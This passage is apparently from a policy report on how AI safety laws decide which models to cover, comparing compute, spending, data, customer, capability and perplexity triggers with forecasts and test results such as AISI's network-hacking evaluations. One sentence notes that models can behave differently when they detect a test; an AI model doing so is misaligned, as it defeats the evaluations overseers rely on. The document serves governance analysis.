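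They acknowledge that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and they propose allowing for this when choosing the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such an approach was attractive while larger pre-training runs drove progress, because regulators could follow that progress by tracking chips and energy. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that post-training had already grown to an estimated 10 to 20% of the total, and that many observers expected it to grow further.

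Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a middle course, in which fine-tuning counts once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The choice of rule can decide whether a law applies. Take an invented model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 1.2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training data:

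| Counting rule | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Fine-tuning only if above 15% (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training and all fine-tuning | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Synthetic data as well | 1.22 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further problems. A training run may fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law must specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning from its users, counting all of its computing would eventually bring it under the law even if it is not especially capable. And if a covered model invents a more efficient design, someone has to decide whether models built on that design are covered too. Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to shift work into whatever the law leaves out.

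Reusing an existing model can also save compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold, so that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could count as having used 2 × 10²⁶. This would cover some models that a plain count of operations leaves out, but regulators would be relying on an estimate instead of a measurement.

Computing done when a model is used, known as inference, is even harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference can usually make up for about 100 times less training. An answer that normally costs 1 cent would cost $1 to $10. A service that gives a million answers a day would pay at least $1 million a day instead of $10,000, so avoiding the threshold this way would be ruinous, but someone who needs only a few hundred answers to plan an attack could easily afford it.

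*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold including inference would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The threshold would become partly an activity trigger, and a developer could not know at release whether every user would stay below it. The paper also notes that the substitution has a limit, since a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference.

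### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these counting problems by making the company the trigger. They object to compute thresholds partly because of how they would be enforced. Developers have a reason to exploit unclear counting rules, so regulators have a reason to audit training practices, and both then spend money on calculations that don't improve safety. They also argue that some capable small models had probably already fallen below the usual thresholds.

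They argue that rules triggered by use can spread to trivial decisions. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision included anything with a material effect on access to them. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment for the post, because the platform's algorithm would affect who saw it. An employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description might have needed one too.

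A court might have rejected such a broad reading, but employers would have had to plan for it. Some would have avoided AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers. Rules triggered by use also take effect late for some dangers. If training leaves a model inclined to deceive people, its users usually can't detect or correct the problem.

A capability trigger can give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and gives a developer information worth $3 million to its business. Without a law, the developer runs the test. Now suppose that finding a dangerous capability brings duties costing $20 million, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance of finding one. The expected cost of testing rises to $5 million, so the developer skips the test, and nobody learns whether the model is dangerous.

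Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because much of what the public knows about AI risks comes from large developers. The two-stage filter partly solves the problem by requiring tests above a compute threshold, but developers would still have a reason not to test thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to a cautiously written trigger covering systems that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities.

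The proposed trigger of $1 billion in yearly research spending is based on a company's spending in the previous calendar year and its plans for the current one. Safety test results have no effect on whether the law applies. This approach is modeled on finance, where products change quickly and American law often regulates the institution. Drug law instead regulates each product, because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

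Rules that cover the company also don't need to define a "new" model. A developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, whether those capabilities came from a new training run or a series of small updates.

A spending test is also hard to escape for companies well above the threshold. A developer can keep each model below a compute threshold, but a spending test adds all of its research spending together. If the threshold were $1 billion, a company that spends $5 billion would have to cut or conceal $4 billion, while one that spends $1.05 billion could escape much more easily by delaying $60 million of purchases from December to January.

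### Split companies and small developers

A developer that spends $2.4 billion might try to divide itself into three companies spending $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already deals with this kind of evasion. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, labour law can treat related businesses as one "integrated enterprise", and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. They add that a sham split would be obvious among so few frontier developers. Their reply is a good answer to splitting, but it helps less against a company that relabels research as ordinary product work, since relabelling leaves the corporate structure unchanged.

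Bommasani and colleagues object to general company tests such as headcount. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small organisation can build an influential model, while a general size test may cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only AI research, so it avoids covering those companies. But it would still miss small developers if they can build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion.

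Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their trigger may miss dangerous capabilities if these spread to many small developers, and they say they have no very good answer. A second company-based rule might work while the number of developers remained manageable. After that, governments might consider restricting the use or possession of powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favor investing heavily in protecting infrastructure.

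They still want a separate rule for the largest developers, whose systems are likely to bring risks nobody has seen before. A company trigger suits that rule, because its purpose is mostly to gather information early. It suits a rule against a known danger much less well, because a small company with a recipe for a biological weapon can do as much harm as a large one.

### Data triggers

A data trigger can encourage companies to do what lawmakers want. If a rule covers models trained on data about dangerous viruses, a developer can avoid the rule by leaving that data out. Doing so serves the rule's purpose if it makes the model less able to help with an attack.

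The wording can also encourage cosmetic changes. The 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer with 600 billion units of biological data and 400 billion of other text could avoid the lower threshold by adding another 250 billion of text, which would cut the biological share from 60% to 48%. Training would take about a quarter more compute, and the model would still train on the same amount of biological data.

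A developer could also put the dangerous data in one model and the ability to use it in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a powerful autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A data trigger applied to each model separately would miss the powerful one.

Sources disagree on how easily outsiders could check training data. Heim and Koessler provisionally rate its amount and quality as medium to high for outside verification, while Bommasani and colleagues warn that even a dataset's size may be impossible to observe without access to the dataset.

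### Customer triggers

A trigger based on the number of users is hard to escape honestly because losing customers is expensive. If a service earns $20 a year from each user, turning away a million people to stay below a limit costs $20 million a year. Heim and Koessler therefore rate user numbers as difficult to circumvent.

Companies may find ways to lower their customer count without serving fewer customers. A developer with 12,000 business customers could sell through one reseller, which might then be its only registered business user. A rule can prevent this by counting the reseller's customers too, but the developer may not know who they are. Developers of freely downloadable models may have no record of their users.

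A system that a developer uses only internally has no outside customers to count, so a user threshold could even encourage developers to keep their strongest systems secret rather than release them.

Like capability triggers, rules that depend on who the customer is can reward ignorance. If extra duties apply only when a seller knows that a buyer is high-risk, the seller gains by not asking. "Know your customer" rules address this by requiring sellers to check identities, but checking everyone is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* observes that proposed rules for data centres used compute thresholds to decide which customers to check. SB 1047, for instance, would have required checks on customers using enough computing to train a covered model. A customer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could divide it among four data centres,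 each of which would handle only 3 × 10²⁵. Detecting this would require the data centres to share information about their customers, or a regulator to collect it from all of them.

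## Counts and forecasts: how many AI models a computing threshold catches

In principle, anyone can count the models a compute threshold catches. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

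### How analysts estimate training compute

Few developers publish their training compute, so analysts work it out from whatever else is public. If a developer discloses a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

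A second method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the training run. The result is uncertain because it depends on utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a range of 20% to 60%. A hypothetical 100-day run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 990 trillion operations a second, would use 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 5.1 × 10²⁶ at 60%.

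Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its training cost. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used this to derive a plausible range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of which is about nine times the bottom.

When a developer discloses none of these things, analysts can still infer compute from test scores. Epoch's researchers fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then use it to estimate compute for other models. To check the method, they hid the known totals one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. In two of the seven published checks, the estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold.

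Some entries on Epoch AI's list depend on judgement. The start-up Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would come to about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much and included it.

The list rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Of the 25 entries with a numerical estimate, 12 are no higher than 2.2 × 10²⁵, so ordinary estimation errors could move several of them across the threshold.

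Errors of this size would also hide any bunching of developers just below a legal threshold. An outsider could not reliably distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. Public estimates can expose a developer that under-reports its compute tenfold, but probably not one that under-reports it by a third.

### Which models and companies are on the list

The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five, and the other developers included Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. American frontier AI laws place duties on developers, so more models from the same developers don't increase the number of companies covered.

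The number of models above the threshold doesn't show how many are dangerous. Three of the 33 (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video. Another is GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and will always exceed 10²⁵, however far newer models surpass it. Epoch AI also looked for specialist biology models above the threshold and had found none as of mid-2025.

To measure over-inclusion, testers would have to check each of the 33 models for dangerous capabilities. Measuring under-inclusion would take much more work, because they would have to examine the models below the threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP, which leaves nearly 300 between that level and the EU's threshold.

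### Forecasts to 2030

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed this threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A model counts as notable if, for example, it advances the state of the art, has many users or cost a lot to train.

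The researchers first estimate the compute used in the largest training run of each future year, based on how much developers spend on chips, how much compute a dollar buys and how long training lasts. If past trends continue, this figure grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. They then assume that other models' compute will be distributed relative to the largest model's much as it was from 2010 to 2024, when a few models used nearly as much as the largest and many used far less. Finally, they draw each year's models at random from that distribution and count those above the threshold.

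The count rises largely because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. If the largest run in some year uses 10²⁸ FLOP, another developer crosses the 10²⁶ threshold with 1% as much compute. A year later, if the trend continues, 0.2% of that year's largest run would be enough.

Two further scenarios show how much depends on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leader:

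| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance that the number falls between 45 and 148. For 10²⁵, the median is 165 and the 90% range is 103 to 306. Epoch's middle case reaches 80 models above 10²⁶ about a year earlier. Both forecasts rely mainly on the same Epoch dataset, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

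The number of models a law covers could differ from these forecasts. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law might count them separately. The dataset also leaves out unannounced models, which SB 53 covers. And the projection doesn't account for the effect of regulation itself, so it doesn't estimate how many developers would stay below a threshold to avoid being regulated.

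The older 10²³ threshold gives some idea of how many models a threshold catches once the leading models are far above it. Epoch AI recorded 11 models above 10²³ in 2020, 81 by 2024 and at least 324 in May 2025.

### Lines that move with the leaders

Hooker's moving percentile is one kind of relative threshold. Another would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. A third would cover a fixed number of the largest models. For example, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

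A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have to rise very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. If Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is taken as the largest run of 2025, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year and would reach 4.6 × 10²⁸ in 2030. A model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 would then be exempt, even though it used more than 20 times as much compute as Grok-3.

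### How soon an ability passes under a line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Suppose an ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After two years it takes 10²⁶, and from then on a developer can build a model with that ability without crossing the American line. In general:

years until the ability passes under the line = log(compute needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly factor)

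Epoch AI describes the yearly factor as not well determined and cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3. The table uses both ends of that range and a value near the middle.

| Compute needed today | Factor of 1.8 a year | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 5.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times the threshold | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
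| 100 times the threshold | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

The leading models of late 2026 took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On these figures, an equally capable model could fall below the 10²⁶ threshold sometime between spring 2028 and late 2030, and below a 10²⁵ threshold between autumn 2029 and late 2034. The accuracy of these dates depends on the yearly factor, which describes average progress. The compute needed for one particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

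A relative threshold would stop covering models of a given ability sooner than a fixed one, because the threshold rises while the compute needed to reach that ability falls. Suppose both thresholds start at a tenth of the leading model's compute, and the relative one then rises 4.6 times a year. A new model as capable as today's leader could fall below the relative threshold in 9 to 13 months, compared with 1.4 to 3.9 years for the fixed one.

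### Strong models below the line

Some capable models have been below the thresholds from the start. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI judges that all three probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, because they are small, but it lists the full-sized o1 and o3 as above that threshold.

Reasoning models also make counting harder. Their test scores reflect computing at answer time as well as training, so Epoch AI does not infer their training compute from the scores. It included o1 and o3 in its count because OpenAI had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for training on that scale.

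DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained, according to the company, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, mainly through reinforcement learning, and reported that R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding.

The company also distilled R1 into smaller models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these models, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, did better than o1-mini on several tests, according to DeepSeek. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Adding the original training would still leave the total below the threshold,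 since even the larger 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 stayed below it.

Users can raise a model's performance further by paying for more computing per answer. If Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of how much training computing this can replace holds for today's models, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ on some tasks.

These cases show that a compute threshold misses capable models, but not that it misses dangerous ones. Scores in mathematics and coding are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

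### The dispute over 10²⁵

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for federal AI safety legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks objected that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the leading models' compute, and so could burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that large laboratories would absorb easily. A week later, California legislators proposed the same figure in AB 1.

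The forecasts partly support Sacks. By the medians in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 10²⁵ threshold would cover about twice as many models as a 10²⁶ threshold at the end of 2028. The true number above 10²⁵ is probably higher, because that threshold is now two or three orders of magnitude below the leading models. Epoch AI warns that at that distance, the total number of models above a threshold could be four or more times its count of notable models.

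Training a model of this size is also becoming affordable for well-funded start-ups. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a 10²⁶-operation run implies $7 million for 10²⁵. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, as Epoch projects for the largest runs, the price would have fallen to about $4 million by late 2026.

AB 1's size test would partly answer the objection, since a start-up that spent $4 million on one training run would probably be far below the level of research spending that triggers the strongest duties. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU also already have to check whether they have passed 10²⁵, although the threshold would be new to those that operate only in America.

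For a known danger, such as help with a biological attack, what a model can do matters more than its distance from the leading models. With the yearly factors above, training with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 could produce an ability that took between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP three years earlier. Few people would worry about a model at the bottom of that range, but the top exceeds the compute used to train today's leading models.

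California's own review may lead in the opposite direction from AB 1, toward a higher threshold. SB 53 asks the California Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The present threshold is about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and keeping the definition at the frontier would mean raising the threshold as that compute grows. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes officials' recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and these may not depend on a threshold.

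A threshold of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ would keep any given ability covered for another 1.4 to 3.9 years. By the median forecasts, it would also add 84 notable models by the end of 2028. Whether the extra coverage is worth the burden depends on how many of those models could do serious harm, which neither forecast estimates.

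## Experiments on AI models: whether dangerous capabilities can be measured reliably enough

Testers check whether a model could do serious harm by giving it a dangerous task in a safe setting and recording whether it succeeds. A capability trigger would depend on such tests, so testing errors would lead to mistakes about who has to obey the law.

### From a threat to a pass mark

A test needs a specific threat. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, but a tester can work with "someone with little training uses a model to take over a company's network". Koessler and colleagues recommend mapping the ways a threat would lead to harm, which helps identify the abilities that would make a model too dangerous.

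The tester then turns the threat into a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and gentic.news reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works without human help, and its score is the number of attempts in which it completes the whole attack. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six.

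To turn these scores into a legal trigger, a legislature would have to choose a pass mark, the score at which a model comes under the rule:

| Pass mark | Early version (3 of 10) | Later version (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | Covered | Covered |
| At least 5 successes in 10 | Not covered | Covered |
| At least 8 successes in 10 | Not covered | Not covered |

The right pass mark depends on the threat. An attacker who can try again without being noticed doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. A high pass mark makes more sense where a single failure would alert the victim.

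Luck also affects the result. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run would get five or more successes in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, while 30 in 100 would narrow the range to between 21% and 40%.

Larger sets of tasks have the same problem near the pass mark. AISI also uses 95 shorter hacking challenges. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives average pass rates on the hardest group of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. A rule with a pass mark of 70% would have covered GPT-5.5 and exempted Mythos Preview, without good evidence that either was more dangerous.

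Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test, because testers can have a model carry out a complete attack on a computer without harming anyone. Biological tests have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, because testers can't let a model help someone release a real virus. These substitutes leave more doubt about what the model would contribute to an attack.

### The tester's effort

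Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can write better prompts, allow more computing per attempt, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, use tools and check its own work. The same model's score can vary widely depending on how much elicitation testers do.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much difference elicitation would make. It forecast that at the start of 2026, models in simple, general-purpose scaffolds would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best available systems 87%. If a law had covered models that scored at least 70% on this benchmark, whether a model was covered could have depended on who built the scaffold. These figures are forecasts for ordinary software work, so they don't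 measure the gap for hacking or biology.

A law could reduce this error by specifying the tools and computing budget that testers must use. But a budget that seems generous for a two-week test may look small after release, when thousands of users have months to find better methods. Regulators could add a safety margin. If they considered a model dangerous at 80% and expected skilled users to add 30 percentage points to the testers' score, they would set the threshold for coverage at 50%. The margin would reduce under-inclusion but increase over-inclusion, because the rules would also cover models that never get near 80%.

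Test results can also depend on who runs the tests. A developer knows its model best but may have a reason not to test it thoroughly. Outside testers have less to gain from a low score, but they often get less time and access. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A law tied to the old version could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and a regulator that switched to the new version would have to choose a new pass mark. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, likewise report that the abilities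 models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### From no successes to all of them

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The testers ran three OpenAI models on it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

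| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Whatever the pass mark on this test, the company's models would have gone from exempt to covered in about four months. A regulator that tested once a year could have missed the change, and one that expected a new model to perform much like its predecessor would have been badly wrong.

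The underlying improvement was probably less abrupt. On a different set of 226 hacking challenges, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). When a task has many steps, steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden jump in the completion rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failed step ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in 72%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, but the example suggests that regulators would get earlier warning from scores on individual steps than from a count of completed attacks.

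Some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models had no internet access. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required.

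AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky requests. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a capability trigger should rely on tests with safeguards on or off. Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer can do. A trigger for duties to prevent theft should use tests with safeguards off, because they measure what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its safeguards.

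### What a failed test can show

The successful runs prove that both Astra models can break into this network under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are inconclusive because, as AISI acknowledges, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Even with the same prompts and tools, a few failed runs are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, yet someone who ran it 100 times would almost certainly get at least one success. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 runs without a success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, that would come to about $50,000. The result would still apply only to the methods they tried, since a stronger method might succeed.

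A law that covered only models testers had shown to be dangerous would miss those whose dangerous abilities nobody had managed to elicit. It would miss fewer if it instead covered every model whose developer could not rule out a dangerous ability. This would also give developers a reason to test, since they would need convincing evidence to gain an exemption, but the law would then cover some harmless models whose developers lacked that evidence.

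OpenAI used the second standard in its own assessment. Its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level. A company can apply such a definition using its own judgement, but if the definition were in a statute, developers and regulators could argue for a long time about how new an attack must be, or how well defended the target.

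### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A single general measure might avoid some of this work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one based on how well a model predicts text. He argues that much of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI.

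During pre-training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that really do come next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to each correct token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call its loss, is 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8. A better model that gives each correct token 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

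overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

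He proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed more broadly that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both proposals concern agreements between developers, but a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger for safety rules.

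Perplexity has an advantage over compute. A compute threshold misses gains from more efficient training methods, but perplexity falls when a model predicts better, however the developer achieved it. Developers can also forecast loss before a large training run, so they could tell whether they were likely to cross a limit.

Developers could reach a limit quickly, though. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If a limit were 0.05 below the newest model's log-perplexity, developers would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

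The data also show that perplexity leaves out a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pre-training. He still considers perplexity useful and wants other laboratories to publish their scores.

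Comparing models from different laboratories is harder than comparing models from the same one, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the −ln terms total 100 for each. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but every developer would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could create a shared test set fairly easily.

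### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praises OpenAI for publishing its data and releases Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. Two Chinese reports on Kaplan's reply give more of the figures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) has the capability scores, and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds the losses. The last column below comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index,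 which Epoch AI publishes.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch's public index ranks the four models in the same order as Anthropic's internal score, so the objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's numbers.

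Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it would give the correct token a probability of zero.

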